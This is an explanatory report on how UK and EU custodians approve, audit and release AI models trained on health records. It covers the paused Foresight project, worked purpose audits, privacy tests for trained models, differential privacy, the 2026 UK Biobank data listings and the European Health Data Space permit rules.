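The researchers published a preprint, an early version of a scientific paper, in August 2026. According to the text medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model before losing access to the data, including one on the full training dataset. They had also tested the model's predictions of COVID-19 outcomes and calculated overall measures of accuracy, but had not yet asked to take those results out of the secure environment.

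medConfidential argues that the publicity in 2025 therefore promised benefits that nobody outside the research team had been able to check. There is something in this. NHS England's case study states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which is a lot to claim for a model without published results, although it also describes the model as still in development. The episode also suggests that the secure environment was working, since the results stayed inside until someone asked to release them.

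Some of medConfidential's other conclusions from the preprint are weaker. For example, it treats an HDR UK email address for people seeking access to the data as evidence that HDR UK was acting as a data controller, but HDR UK could have answered those emails without making the decisions about the data.

According to medConfidential, the preprint credits Cathie Sudlow with coordinating approvals for the project and also lists her as an author. Sudlow is a former chief scientist of HDR UK and wrote the government's review of health data. Scientists often share authorship with people who organised access to data, and this need not be improper. But a project's approval looks less independent if someone who coordinated it also shares the credit for the results.

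By then the government had changed the rule at the centre of the dispute. medConfidential reports that a new direction in 2026 authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP data, and calls this the formal end of a promise to patients. Policy was already moving this way when the project was paused in May 2025. That month, NHS England wrote to GPs about opening OpenSAFELY, a separate secure platform for analysing GP records, to research on other subjects, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

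There is a good argument for widening the dataset's purpose beyond the pandemic. Sudlow told a parliamentary committee that access to linked data had clearly helped during the pandemic and could do as much or more for heart disease, cancer and dementia. Restricting such a useful dataset to one disease forever would be odd. But some patients may have chosen not to opt out because they thought their records would be used only for the pandemic. If the government can widen the purpose later, people have less reason to trust the next limit it sets.

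A new direction also cannot show that the earlier training was lawful. It may simplify getting permission if the researchers apply again, and the AGD could then consider the model they actually want to build.

The project is still on hold. In 2026, after the preprint came out, medConfidential described it as paused, and NHS England does the same in its case study. According to medConfidential, HDR UK never took Foresight to the AGD after the pause, but did ask NHS England to let it move work to a secure environment in Wales. Moving the work would not settle whether its purpose was acceptable.

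### Which check would have caught the problem?

The AGD is the most likely candidate. When it finally saw projects from the consortium, it quickly asked whether COVID-19 was central to them, whether they involved AI and what would happen to any model afterwards. But the group met two weeks after the pause, so the row over Foresight may have made it stricter than it would have been in 2023. NHS England could also have overridden the group, though the group's objection would have been published.

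The GP Profession Advisory Group would probably have caught the problem as well. Much of the GPs' complaint was that nobody had told them, which a single meeting before training would have fixed. The group might have asked the researchers to narrow the project, or to leave out GP data until they had wider permission.

The consortium's board reviewed and approved Foresight. Its members knew the data well and wanted research to happen, which helped them spot poor studies but was less useful for noticing when a good study went beyond its legal permission. NHS England's representative was there to protect the NHS's interests under the agreement. Foresight was one of dozens of projects the board had to consider, most with COVID-19 in the title, so it may not have stood out.

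The other checks were unlikely to catch the problem. Ethics committees need not review research on anonymous data, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group had no reason to be involved because the researchers did not receive identifiable information. The secure environment controlled who could see the records and what could leave, but a general model trained there looks much like a narrow one. The medical device regulator had no product to examine, and the ICO became involved after the model had been trained.

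Auditors reviewing the project's purpose before training would have had good reason to ask whether pandemic data could be used for everything it intended, and they could have done so without opening any records. The project's title described a study of the pandemic, but the model was designed to predict almost any medical event, and its developers hoped to use it for general prevention and planning.

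## What can be audited before a model is trained?

Before the admissions team trains anything, an auditor can examine its plans and the records it wants to use. Nobody can check in advance how well the model will predict, which patients it will work badly for or whose details it will memorise, because these depend on the finished model. Most parts of a project raise some questions that an auditor can answer before training and others that must wait until the model exists.

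| Part of the project | What an auditor can check before training | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is the intended use specific enough to test? | Does the use bring the benefit? |
| Data | Who is missing, and how do clinicians record each field? | Do the missing groups get worse predictions? |
| Prediction target | Does it measure what the purpose needs? | How accurately does the model predict it? |
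| Model design | Do the model's type and size make memorisation likely? | What has it memorised? |
| Evaluation plan | Which groups will the team test, and what result counts as failure? | The results |
| Release plan | Who will get the model, and does the secure environment allow that? | Is this particular model safe to release? |

### The data protection impact assessment

Training a model on a large set of identifiable health records will normally require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In it, the data controller must set out at least:

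- what it will do with the data, and why
- whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- the risks to the people concerned
- what it will do about those risks

It must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate the people whose data it will use.

A controller could fit much of a purpose audit into this document. Nobody can judge whether ten years of prescriptions are necessary without knowing exactly what the model will predict. The risks to people include unfair treatment as well as loss of privacy, so the assessment should also cover the risk that a sick patient gets a low score. But the controller may think mainly about leaks, and the law doesn't require it to publish the result.

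### An impact assessment for NHS scans

An algorithmic impact assessment covers a system's wider effects on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the NHS AI Lab designed one for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed national collection of scans for AI research. According to techUK's *AI Leaders Lunchtime Lecture Series*, they reviewed earlier assessments and interviewed twenty people, and only Canada was then using such assessments in practice.

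The process has seven steps, according to the user guide, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022):

1. The project team spends two or three hours answering the questions in a template, and one member spends another hour or two writing up the answers.
2. The team sends the template to the platform's data access committee, which screens the application.
3. The NHS AI Lab holds a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss the project. A rapporteur writes an independent account for the committee.
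4. The team revises its answers after the workshop.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment if the application succeeds.
7. The team revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the system or its users change significantly.

The template starts with the project's intended use, its inputs and outputs, and the people it will affect. It then covers common ethical problems, such as a system gradually being used for purposes nobody planned. The team imagines best and worst cases, both when the system works as intended and when it fails. Finally, the team lists possible harms, rates how important, urgent, difficult and detectable each one is, and plans how to reduce them.

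Imagining how a system could cause harm while working as intended is especially useful for the admissions model, which could be accurate and still direct help away from people who live far from a hospital. Patients at the workshop might well point this out, because they know how hard the journey is. But none of the seven steps requires anyone to compare the prediction target with the records.

The first step of the assessment takes a team only three to five hours, but holding a workshop for every project would be much more work for the NHS. Applicants also had to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). According to the NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a trial of the seven-step assessment was under way for national imaging collections, such as the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. It is unclear whether any team completed all seven steps, or whether doing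 so changed a project.

### Registered protocols and dataset documentation

A team registers its protocol, the plan for its study, by putting a dated copy in a public registry before it has any results. If a team that planned to predict preventable admissions later switches to all admissions, anyone can see the change.

Registration doesn't improve a bad plan, but the protocol can set in advance the prediction target, the patient groups to test, the test data and the result that would count as failure. It can still leave the model's design open, since AI developers can reasonably object that they need to try many designs before one works.

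A secure environment can set aside some data that researchers never see and use it to test the finished model. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from DARE UK, a programme that develops shared infrastructure for research on sensitive data, proposes this as a check for privacy risks. Holding back data would also stop a team from adjusting its model until it did well on the test patients.

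Dataset documentation describes who collected the records and why, which patients are missing, and when coding practices changed. The researchers in Cheshire and Merseyside could have learned from it about the missing insulin prescriptions. A custodian has to write it only once for all the teams that use the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021) also included advice to the NHS on dataset documentation.

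### A worked purpose audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A region has 400,000 adults, of whom 24,000 (6%) had an emergency admission last year. The team's stated purpose is to find adults whose health is likely to get worse within twelve months, so GPs can help them earlier. The GPs can contact 40,000 patients a year. The custodian's analysts do the counting for the audit, so the team doesn't need access to the records yet.

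**Does the target measure need for care?** The auditor picks a condition that often leads to emergency admissions, such as severe lung disease, and compares two districts that each have 1,000 adults with it. In the north, near the hospital, 300 had an emergency admission, compared with 180 in the south, an hour away.

A model trained on these admissions could predict a risk of 30% for northern patients and 18% for southern ones. If GPs call everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, they will call all the northern patients and none of the southern ones. Hiding patients' addresses from the model may not help, because their past hospital visits partly reveal where they live.

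Perhaps the southern patients are simply healthier. But 75 of them died during the year, compared with 60 in the north. The auditor therefore tries a broader target that counts anyone who had an emergency admission or died. Of the patients who died, 40 in the north and 20 in the south had already had an admission, so the totals are:

- north: 300 + (60 − 40) = 320, or 32%
- south: 180 + (75 − 20) = 235, or 23.5%

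The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 8.5, but the southern patients still fall below the cut-off. Two GPs then read 200 records from each district without knowing where the patients live or whether they were admitted. They judge that 62 northern and 66 southern patients needed earlier help, which is no real difference in a sample this size.

The auditor asks the team to use the broader target, set a separate cut-off for each district and test the model against the GPs' judgements. These changes are still imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have less information in their records, and the two GPs may have missed some of their needs.

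**Is each field necessary?**

| Field requested | What the auditor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of diagnoses and prescriptions | Only 30% of patients have coded records older than ten years | Supply ten years |
| Date of birth | Age matters, but the exact day doesn't | Supply age in years |
| Full postcode | The team needs to compare districts, but the model could learn that distant patients need less help | Supply the district, for testing and cut-offs only |
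| Free-text notes | The team says only that they "may improve accuracy" | Leave out |
| Ethnicity | The team cannot check for unequal performance without it | Supply for testing only |

Taking less data is not always fairer, because a team without ethnicity data cannot check whether its model works poorly for one ethnic group.

**Are there enough cases in small groups?** The team plans to train on 80% of patients and test on the other 20%. Suppose the model identifies half of the test patients who go on to have an emergency admission. The 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of test patients who have an emergency admission.

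| Group | Adults | Emergency admissions | In the test data | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400,000 | 24,000 | 4,800 | ±1.4 points |
| Patients who need an interpreter | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | ±15 points |
| Homeless patients | 600 | 90 | 18 | ±23 points |
| Traveller patients | 250 | 20 | 4 | Too few to be useful |

For patients who need an interpreter, the model might find 35% of cases or 65%, and the planned test could not show which. The team could instead divide the patients into five parts and train five models, each on four parts, then test each model on the fifth. That would use all 200 admissions and reduce the margin of error to about 7 percentage points. For Traveller patients the margin would still be about 22 points, so the team must either get data from other regions or tell GPs that nobody knows how well the model works for this group.

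**Which later uses does the purpose exclude?** The stated purpose covers GPs in this region offering people extra help. Planning hospital staffing, using the model elsewhere or selling it would need a new application. The auditor also rules out setting insurance premiums, ranking GP practices and withdrawing care from people with low scores.

The custodian can put these limits in the data sharing agreement. If the model leaves the environment, its licence also needs to include them, and DARE UK recommends that the licence name the permitted purpose. In one of DARE UK's scenarios, researchers build a model to help drug users at risk of insolvency, but an employment agency uses it to work out whether a job applicant was in the study and therefore takes drugs.

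### Models without a fixed use

The worked audit relies on the team knowing what its model will predict. Developers of general-purpose models such as Foresight often don't know this when training begins, because people find uses for the models later.

Such models are becoming common. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on modelling intensive care patients, lists several. One, CoMET, was trained on the records of 118 million patients in 310 health systems. Another group trained models on intensive care stays, then added probes to predict events later in the stay. Probes are small extra models that take the main model's internal numbers as input, and they let someone add a prediction target after the main model has been trained.

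Every check in the audit becomes harder when a model is trained to predict the whole record. Almost any field looks necessary, because the model has to predict all of them. The model can also pick up differences in access to care for every condition at once. Foresight's developers planned to test about 1,500 diseases. A computer could easily count the cases in ten patient groups for each disease, but nobody could consider all 15,000 counts one by one.

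Performance also varies greatly between uses. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), one model scored 0.83 for dementia and 0.81 for heart failure, but only 0.57 for multiple sclerosis (higher is better). For epilepsy, it did slightly worse than a comparison model. A custodian that approved this model as "useful for predicting disease" would have approved it for some diseases it predicts poorly.

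General models could help protect privacy, because one team could train a model for twenty others to use, instead of all twenty receiving the raw records. A custodian could keep most of this benefit by reviewing the project in two stages. It would first decide whether to allow the training, with the finished model staying inside the environment. Each new use would then need its own application that names the target, gives case counts for small groups and lists excluded uses. This would slow researchers down, but each application would be much smaller than a request for the original data.

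UK LLC, a research environment that holds data from long-running population studies and linked records, already requires applicants to explain how they will keep an AI model within their project's scope. Under its May 2026 policy, a team that wants to add AI to an approved project needs new ethics approval and ultimately a new application.

### Testing a trained model for patient details

Once a model exists, staff at the secure environment can test what it reveals. DARE UK describes three risks: researchers might leave personal data in a model by accident, researchers might hide data in the file on purpose, and outsiders might attack the model after its release. The simpler checks it recommends include having staff read the training code, allow only certain file types and make sure the model is much smaller than the dataset, since a file of similar size might contain a copy of the records.

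Staff also simulate outside attacks. In one kind, the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data had cancer, this would reveal that the person had it too. In another, the attacker tries to infer an unknown detail about a person. In one of DARE UK's examples, an attacker who knows an MP's age and some of the MP's health problems uses a model to infer that the MP is probably overweight.

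*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software that runs both kinds of test. For the second kind, the software hides one detail in each record and counts how often it can work out that detail from the model, both for patients in the training data and for patients outside it. In an invented example, if it succeeds for 12% of training patients and 8% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about its training patients beyond general medical patterns.

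An attack's average success rate can hide serious leaks. It looks fine, for example, if the attack identifies ten patients with certainty but does no better than chance on the other 9,990. Smith and colleagues therefore include worst-case tests, which give the simulated attacker more information than a real one would probably have. These tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk, so a model that fails them may be fairly safe in practice.

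Part of SACRO-ML works before training, warning researchers about settings that are likely to produce a model that leaks patient data. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the usual default settings let it create a final group of one person. The environment can set a higher minimum group size in a file that researchers cannot edit. This saves them from spending weeks on a model that staff will refuse to release.

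These risks are real, but when DARE UK searched the literature in 2022, it found no data breaches from trained models, though it found many from other sources.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Simulated attacks can only show that a model withstood the attacks someone tried. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one person's record can change the result of training. Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, *d* and *d′*, that differ by one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

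P[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing one patient can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. The chance can rise by about 11% if ε is 0.1 and nearly triple if ε is 1.

To protect privacy during training, the software limits how much each record can change the model, adds random noise to the changes and picks records at random for each step. It also keeps a running total of the privacy lost.

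The noise makes the model less accurate, probably most of all for small groups. For example, if an analyst publishes the number of emergency admissions with ε set at 0.1, the standard method shifts the count by about 10 on average, up or down. That is an error of 0.04% for the region's 24,000 admissions, but 50% for the 20 admissions among Traveller patients.

Developers often choose a much larger ε to preserve accuracy. Ballyk and colleagues used values from 10 to 20 for a model that generates artificial patient records, a range they describe as consistent with other large data releases. But e^10 is about 22,000 and e^20 is about 485 million, so the formal guarantee is extremely weak. The noise may still make real attacks harder, which is a reason to run the simulated attacks as well.

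The private model's output was easier to distinguish from real data in a test on simple artificial waves. A program that tried to tell real data from generated data scored 0.213 against the private model and 0.089 against the ordinary one, where a lower score means the generated data is more realistic. Even so, kidney specialists who reviewed patient profiles rated both models' output as comparable to real data. These results concern generated records, so the admissions team can't use them to estimate how much accuracy its own model would lose.

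Differential privacy also does little to protect groups. A model that reveals that nearly all men of a certain age at one clinic use cocaine harms each of them, even if no single record had much effect on the model.

### Can the model leave?

DARE UK reported in 2022 that researchers had interviewed staff at 14 UK and six international secure environments and found that none had mature procedures for checking a trained model. It proposed that either the environment test a model and release it if it passes, or a trusted organisation host it and limit who may use it and how often. Hosting suits models that may contain personal data, but someone has to fund it for as long as GPs use the model.

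More detailed methods have followed. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models by the type of output they produce, so that staff don't need to understand every new algorithm. Some models store records, and these need either anonymised training data or controlled access. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out 28 recommendations, from project design to release, and names who is responsible for each. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do.

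The rules still vary widely:

- UK LLC lets no AI model in or out.
- Under Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers may train a model for use inside its environment, but it won't approve a project that aims to export one.
- The environment for North East England and North Cumbria doesn't allow trained models out either, according to Ball (2025), in *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy*, although its data access committee can make exceptions.
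- NHS England's environment releases aggregated results with counts under 10 hidden. Its rules, in the NHS's *Output your results*, don't mention trained models.
- Dementias Platform UK assesses a model's risks before considering release and has developed secure hosting, according to *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*.
- Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), researchers document the model's purpose and training, and staff use SACRO-ML's results to decide whether to release it, ask for changes or refuse.

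The admissions team could therefore train the same model in two regions but be able to give it to GPs in only one. The team needs to establish before training whether the model can leave the secure environment, because a model that can't is little use to a GP unless someone hosts it. Applicants have to address this at the start under Genomics England's rule, and also in the northern environment, where a committee reviews a project's expected outputs when the team applies.

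The Eastern England environment also tested a fuller review in the VISTA project. Cambridge University Hospitals led the 14-month project, which received £393,725, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*. Researchers fill in a questionnaire about their proposed model, staff assess its risks before training, and SACRO-ML tests the finished model. Clarke and others conclude in a project report that these checks can fit into real research without disrupting analysis, but that users need clearer guidance and better introductory materials.

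VISTA was one of six projects that tested new tools in more than ten UK environments. DARE UK reports that the remaining barriers to wider use were mainly governance, policy and coordination rather than technology alone.

VISTA is an encouraging sign that staff can run such a review, but neither account of it gives how many models staff assessed, changed or refused. Its checks also mostly concerned privacy. To test purpose audits, a custodian could choose half of its incoming AI proposals at random for an audit and give the rest its usual review. Clinicians who didn't know which proposals had been audited could then judge whether each finished model found the patients it was meant to help.

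## Is research checked against the purpose that was approved?

An audit before training can examine only what a team plans to do. Once the admissions team has its data, the custodian needs a way to find out what the model really predicts and to stop the work if it no longer fits the approved purpose.

The data sharing agreement lets the custodian stop it. Finding out is harder, because every source of information has a gap:

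| Source | What the custodian can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Who opened which tables, and when | Why they opened them |
| Annual reports | What the team says it has done | Anything the team leaves out |
| Amendment requests | Changes the team asks to make | Changes the team thinks are too small to mention |
| Audits | How a recipient stores, uses and deletes data | Recipients that nobody audits |
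| Publications | Whether the finished study matches the application | Work that nobody publishes |
| Public registers | Objections from outsiders | Projects that have drifted from their entry |

A custodian that finds a breach can suspend access, end the agreement or ban the institution. These penalties matter a great deal to a team halfway through its project, but much less to one that has already trained its model and taken it elsewhere.

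### NHS England's audits

NHS England audits some of the organisations that receive its data and publishes the reports. The auditors check whether a recipient uses the data as its agreement allows, who can access the data, and how the recipient transfers, stores and destroys them. They list any breaches of the agreement and give the recipient an overall risk rating. The audits can't show how common breaches are among recipients that weren't audited.

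An audit of purpose could catch a company that used hospital records for marketing. It is less likely to catch a change in what a model is trained to predict if the agreement is loosely worded.

According to medConfidential, NHS England also carried out a "consent audit" of UK Biobank, which UK Biobank says it passed. Judging by its name, the audit covered what volunteers had agreed to, rather than what thousands of researchers then did with their data. The researchers' use of the data became a public issue in 2026.

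### How UK Biobank approves a project

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. Unlike the patients in Foresight's training data, they explicitly agreed that researchers around the world could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. In June, after sellers in China had offered some of the data online, UK Biobank (2026) published an Oversight Committee report that gives the fullest account of how the charity enforces these terms.

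An institution applying to UK Biobank must first show a record of genuine health research. In its application, it then summarises the project, confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest, and names the tier of data it wants. UK Biobank's epidemiologists and Ethox, an outside ethics centre, review the summary. The Access Committee, which the charity's board leads, refers some applications to ethics advisers or a panel of participants. A project doesn't need its own NHS ethics review, because UK Biobank's approval as a research tissue bank covers it.

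At first, a team had to name its question before it received any data, and it received only the data for that question. In 2016 and 2017 the Access Committee began to allow "hypothesis-generating" projects, in which researchers receive a broad dataset and explore it. This approach has good scientific reasons behind it, since geneticists often search the whole genome for differences that nobody predicted. But few analyses would fall outside a purpose as broad as exploration, so anyone who checks the project later has little to compare it with.

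When a team reports its papers and patents, UK Biobank staff check them against the approved application and check that the authors include the registered researchers. If something doesn't match, they ask the institution to explain. Institutions must also declare that they are keeping to their contracts. UK Biobank calls these declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but institutions make them only once a year.

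Comparing papers with applications is a check on purpose, but it happens after the work is done and depends on what researchers choose to write. UK Biobank requires researchers to publish their findings, but a paper on a model's accuracy need not mention everything the model's owner does with it. UK Biobank acknowledges that some researchers have used data for purposes outside their applications, including some that would not count as health research, but it gives no figures.

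### Approved uses that people disputed

Some of the fiercest arguments have been about who should get access. UK Biobank says 31 participants withdrew after newspapers reported that insurance companies had used its data. Reports about researchers in China led another 166 to withdraw.

medConfidential says UK Biobank later stopped supplying insurers. The group also alleges that the charity approved a project giving undergraduates in China real data for exercises, and that a company with links to eugenicists still has access. These are a campaign group's allegations, and they would need confirmation from project records.

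UK Biobank has rejected a related Guardian story, which drew on a video transcript to report a group's alleged use of the data for "race science". UK Biobank replied that nobody could rely on the group's statements as fact, that it does not allow such research, and that it would immediately revoke a researcher's access if there were evidence of misuse. That policy is right, but it depends on someone finding the evidence, and in this case journalists were looking for it.

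Better enforcement would not have settled the argument about insurers, because an insurer might study heart disease exactly as its application described and still learn something useful for setting premiums. If participants object to that, the problem is the original approval or how broadly UK Biobank interprets the public interest.

### How participants' data got out

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records without names.

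UK Biobank traced one listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login and exported the data. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account, involving a temporary employee. UK Biobank could not independently verify either account. The remaining listing led to two projects, and its origin is still unclear. UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible. It believes nobody bought data through the listings.

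According to these accounts, the approved purpose made no difference in at least two of the three cases, because the people who took the data had never applied to use them. Even a long review of both projects by an ethics committee or access board would not have prevented the exports.

The platform made the exports fairly easy. From 2012 researchers could download participants' data to their own computers, which UK Biobank describes as the only feasible way to share large datasets at the time. In 2024 it moved almost all new work onto its online Research Analysis Platform and blocked downloads of the files it supplied. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether a "results" file was really a modified copy of the records. In the House of Lords debate published in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a Liberal Democrat peer rejected the idea that "a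 few bad apples" were to blame, because the platform allowed downloads.

The company that runs the platform monitors it for unusual downloads but raises alerts only after they have happened, and none of UK Biobank's own controls detected the listings. The charity has since obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024, which are very large and may be incomplete.

Older copies may be a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have failed to confirm deleting the data after their contracts ended. Some researchers have also accidentally posted participants' records while publishing their code. The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks through GitHub, a site for sharing code.

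UK Biobank knows of nobody who has identified a participant from the data without that person's cooperation. By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing because of the incident, about one in 2,700 of those the charity could contact. Many were angrier that they had heard the news from the media first.

### What UK Biobank changed in 2026

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, the day a minister told the House of Commons about the listings. Its board then accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations. The committee was not very independent. According to UK Biobank, its members were three of the charity's trustees and two outside members of its information governance committee, and an independent cyber expert helped them.

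UK Biobank's main change is an airlock, a system that checks every file before it leaves the platform. Staff will check the files at first, and software should take over much of the work in 2027. UK Biobank will also set up a security team, review its access procedures and consider tougher sanctions. Its contracts already let it audit whether institutions have deleted old data, and the committee told it to start these audits where the risk is greatest.

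The closure gave the charity unusual leverage, because an institution that ignored reminders for years now has a strong reason to respond. Chief executive Rory Collins (2026) explains in *UKB-RAP* that researchers will regain access only if they and their institutions have completed the required training, filed their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects.

UK Biobank faces similar pressure from the organisations that supply it with health records. In 2025, it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP data would not go onto the platform until output checks were in place. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, reopening the platform also requires the data suppliers' approval. Withholding the data that projects need may be the most effective enforcement available to NHS England, which could never inspect thousands of UK Biobank projects itself.

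Restoring the platform has also been slow. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect it back in early May, then planned a phased return from September. On 22 October it announced that a security firm had cleared the platform, but it was still waiting for approval from the government and the data controllers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

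Nearly all these reforms concern data leaving the platform. Of the nine recommendations, only the review of access procedures directly addresses whether researchers do the work they applied to do. An airlock should stop a file of participants' records, but it would let through a table of averages from an unapproved study, as long as the table identified no one.

### Why AI makes drift harder to see

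An ordinary study leaves evidence of its purpose. If a team with permission to study asthma publishes a paper on schizophrenia, anyone who compares the paper with the application will notice.

People can use a trained model for new purposes without requesting more data. A hospital that adopts the admissions model to help GPs might later use the scores to plan bed use, and then to decide which patients to discharge first. It would run the model on its own patients' records, so the custodian's logs would record none of these uses.

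A project can also drift from its approved purpose during training, as when the admissions team switches from predicting preventable admissions to predicting all emergency admissions. If only 6,000 of the region's 24,000 adults with an emergency admission had a preventable one, three-quarters of the patients the model then learns to identify are people GPs could not have kept out of hospital.

Switching to a purpose that wasn't approved may take one line of code. The researchers, the tables they open and the project's entry in the public register all stay the same, so nobody else is likely to notice unless the team asks for an amendment.

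Datasets can grow in the same way. A team that retrains its model every year might add another year of records, then mental health diagnoses, then records from a neighbouring county. Each addition looks minor, but a custodian might have refused the final dataset if the team had asked for it at the start. UK LLC's rule that a team must reapply before adding AI to a project would not apply to these additions, because the project already uses AI.

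When a project ends, an institution could truthfully confirm that it had deleted every record while keeping a model it had trained on them. UK Biobank thinks there is a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' data, and its Oversight Committee wants a faster review of that risk. Contracts therefore need to cover what happens to the model as well as the data.

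### What continuing checks would cost

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight should continue for as long as researchers hold or use the data. Inoue argues that this oversight should be proportionate and should supplement the first review, not replace it.

UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. That is roughly one for every 360 of the about 28,600 researchers it emailed when the platform closed. Those staff would check only for participants' records. A custodian needs people who understand the research to judge whether a project has kept to its purpose, and they are scarcer and more expensive.

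The closure cut off analyses partway through and put thesis deadlines at risk, though most of the researchers affected had presumably followed the rules. Teams whose applications were under review must apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). The charity has extended existing projects by six months, but it doesn't expect to release new data until the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

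This partly supports having checks, because most of the harm came from having to shut everyone out. UK Biobank was already buying an automated airlock when the listings appeared. If it had been working by April, it would probably have stopped the exports while letting everyone else keep working.

The same argument is weaker when applied to purpose. A custodian that questioned every change to a model would frustrate researchers, who may try dozens of targets and settings before finding one that works. It makes more sense to check the version they intend to use. The team could record its approved prediction target in a short file, and software could flag any difference between that and the model's target when the team asks to release the model or starts using its scores. A person would then read only the flagged cases.

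Random checks would help find the changes that software misses. A custodian with 1,000 active projects might need one day to compare each with its application. Checking them all would occupy about five people for a year, but checking 100 at random would take one person less than six months. If five of those 100 had departed from their applications, the custodian could estimate that between 2% and 11% of all its projects had done so, and decide whether that justified hiring four more people to check every project.

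## How does the European Union decide who may train AI on health data?

From 2029, public authorities in the European Union will decide which projects may reuse health data, a decision that UK custodians mostly make themselves for the records they hold. If an authority approves a project, hospitals will have to hand over the data. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which created the European Health Data Space (EHDS), requires every member state to have at least one such authority, called a health data access body.

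The duty to supply data also applies to private clinics, disease registries and makers of wellness apps, though very small firms are generally exempt. An access body can fine data holders for each day they deliberately obstruct a request. The UK's Health Data Research Service has no comparable power over custodians.

The regulation became law in March 2025 but applies in stages:

- **26 March 2027:** countries must have named their access bodies, and the European Commission must have set the application forms and security requirements.
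- **26 March 2029:** the rules on reuse start to apply to most data, including GP and hospital records.
- **26 March 2031:** they extend to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health.
- **26 March 2035:** countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network.

National systems such as those in Finland and France decide applications while EU preparations continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) sets out how a board of national representatives will work to keep countries consistent. The Commission has also published draft rules on how data holders must describe their datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

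### An application to train an algorithm

If the admissions team worked in an EU country in 2029, it would send the access body one application covering both hospital and GP records. The application would have to explain in detail how the team would use the data and what benefit it expected. It would also have to name everyone who would see the records, justify any need for data that aren't anonymous, and list the software and computing power the team needed.

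The access body first checks whether the purpose is one of six permitted. Public health, policymaking and official statistics are open only to public bodies. The others are teaching, scientific research and improving care. The admissions team would choose research, since the European Union's regulation gives "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" as an example of it. The research must contribute to public health or to high-quality, safe care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company can apply on the same grounds as a university.

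The regulation also bans some uses outright. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums. It also prohibits using the data for advertising, for developing harmful products, or for anything that conflicts with national ethics law.

These bans are stricter than a general requirement of public benefit, but they cover what people do with data obtained under a permit. An insurer that bought the finished admissions model and ran it on its own customers' records would not be using the permit data, so the ban on setting premiums might not apply. The access body could guard against this by adding a permit condition on who may receive the model.

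To get a permit, the team must pass all of these tests:

- The purpose is on the permitted list.
- The requested data are necessary, adequate and proportionate for that purpose.
- The team has a lawful basis under data protection law and, if it wants coded records, has shown that anonymous data would not do.
- The team has suitable qualifications and expertise.
- It has adequate safeguards against misuse.
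- Any ethics assessment that national law requires is in order.

The body also considers risks to national security and to confidential government databases. It must issue the permit if the application passes every test and refuse it if the application fails any, so it cannot turn down a project merely because it finds the idea uninteresting.

The word "adequate" allows for a purpose audit, as it does in UK data protection law. But under the EU regulation, an access body could refuse a permit before training if the team can't show that past admissions suit its aim. The regulation doesn't specifically require applicants to name a prediction target, though.

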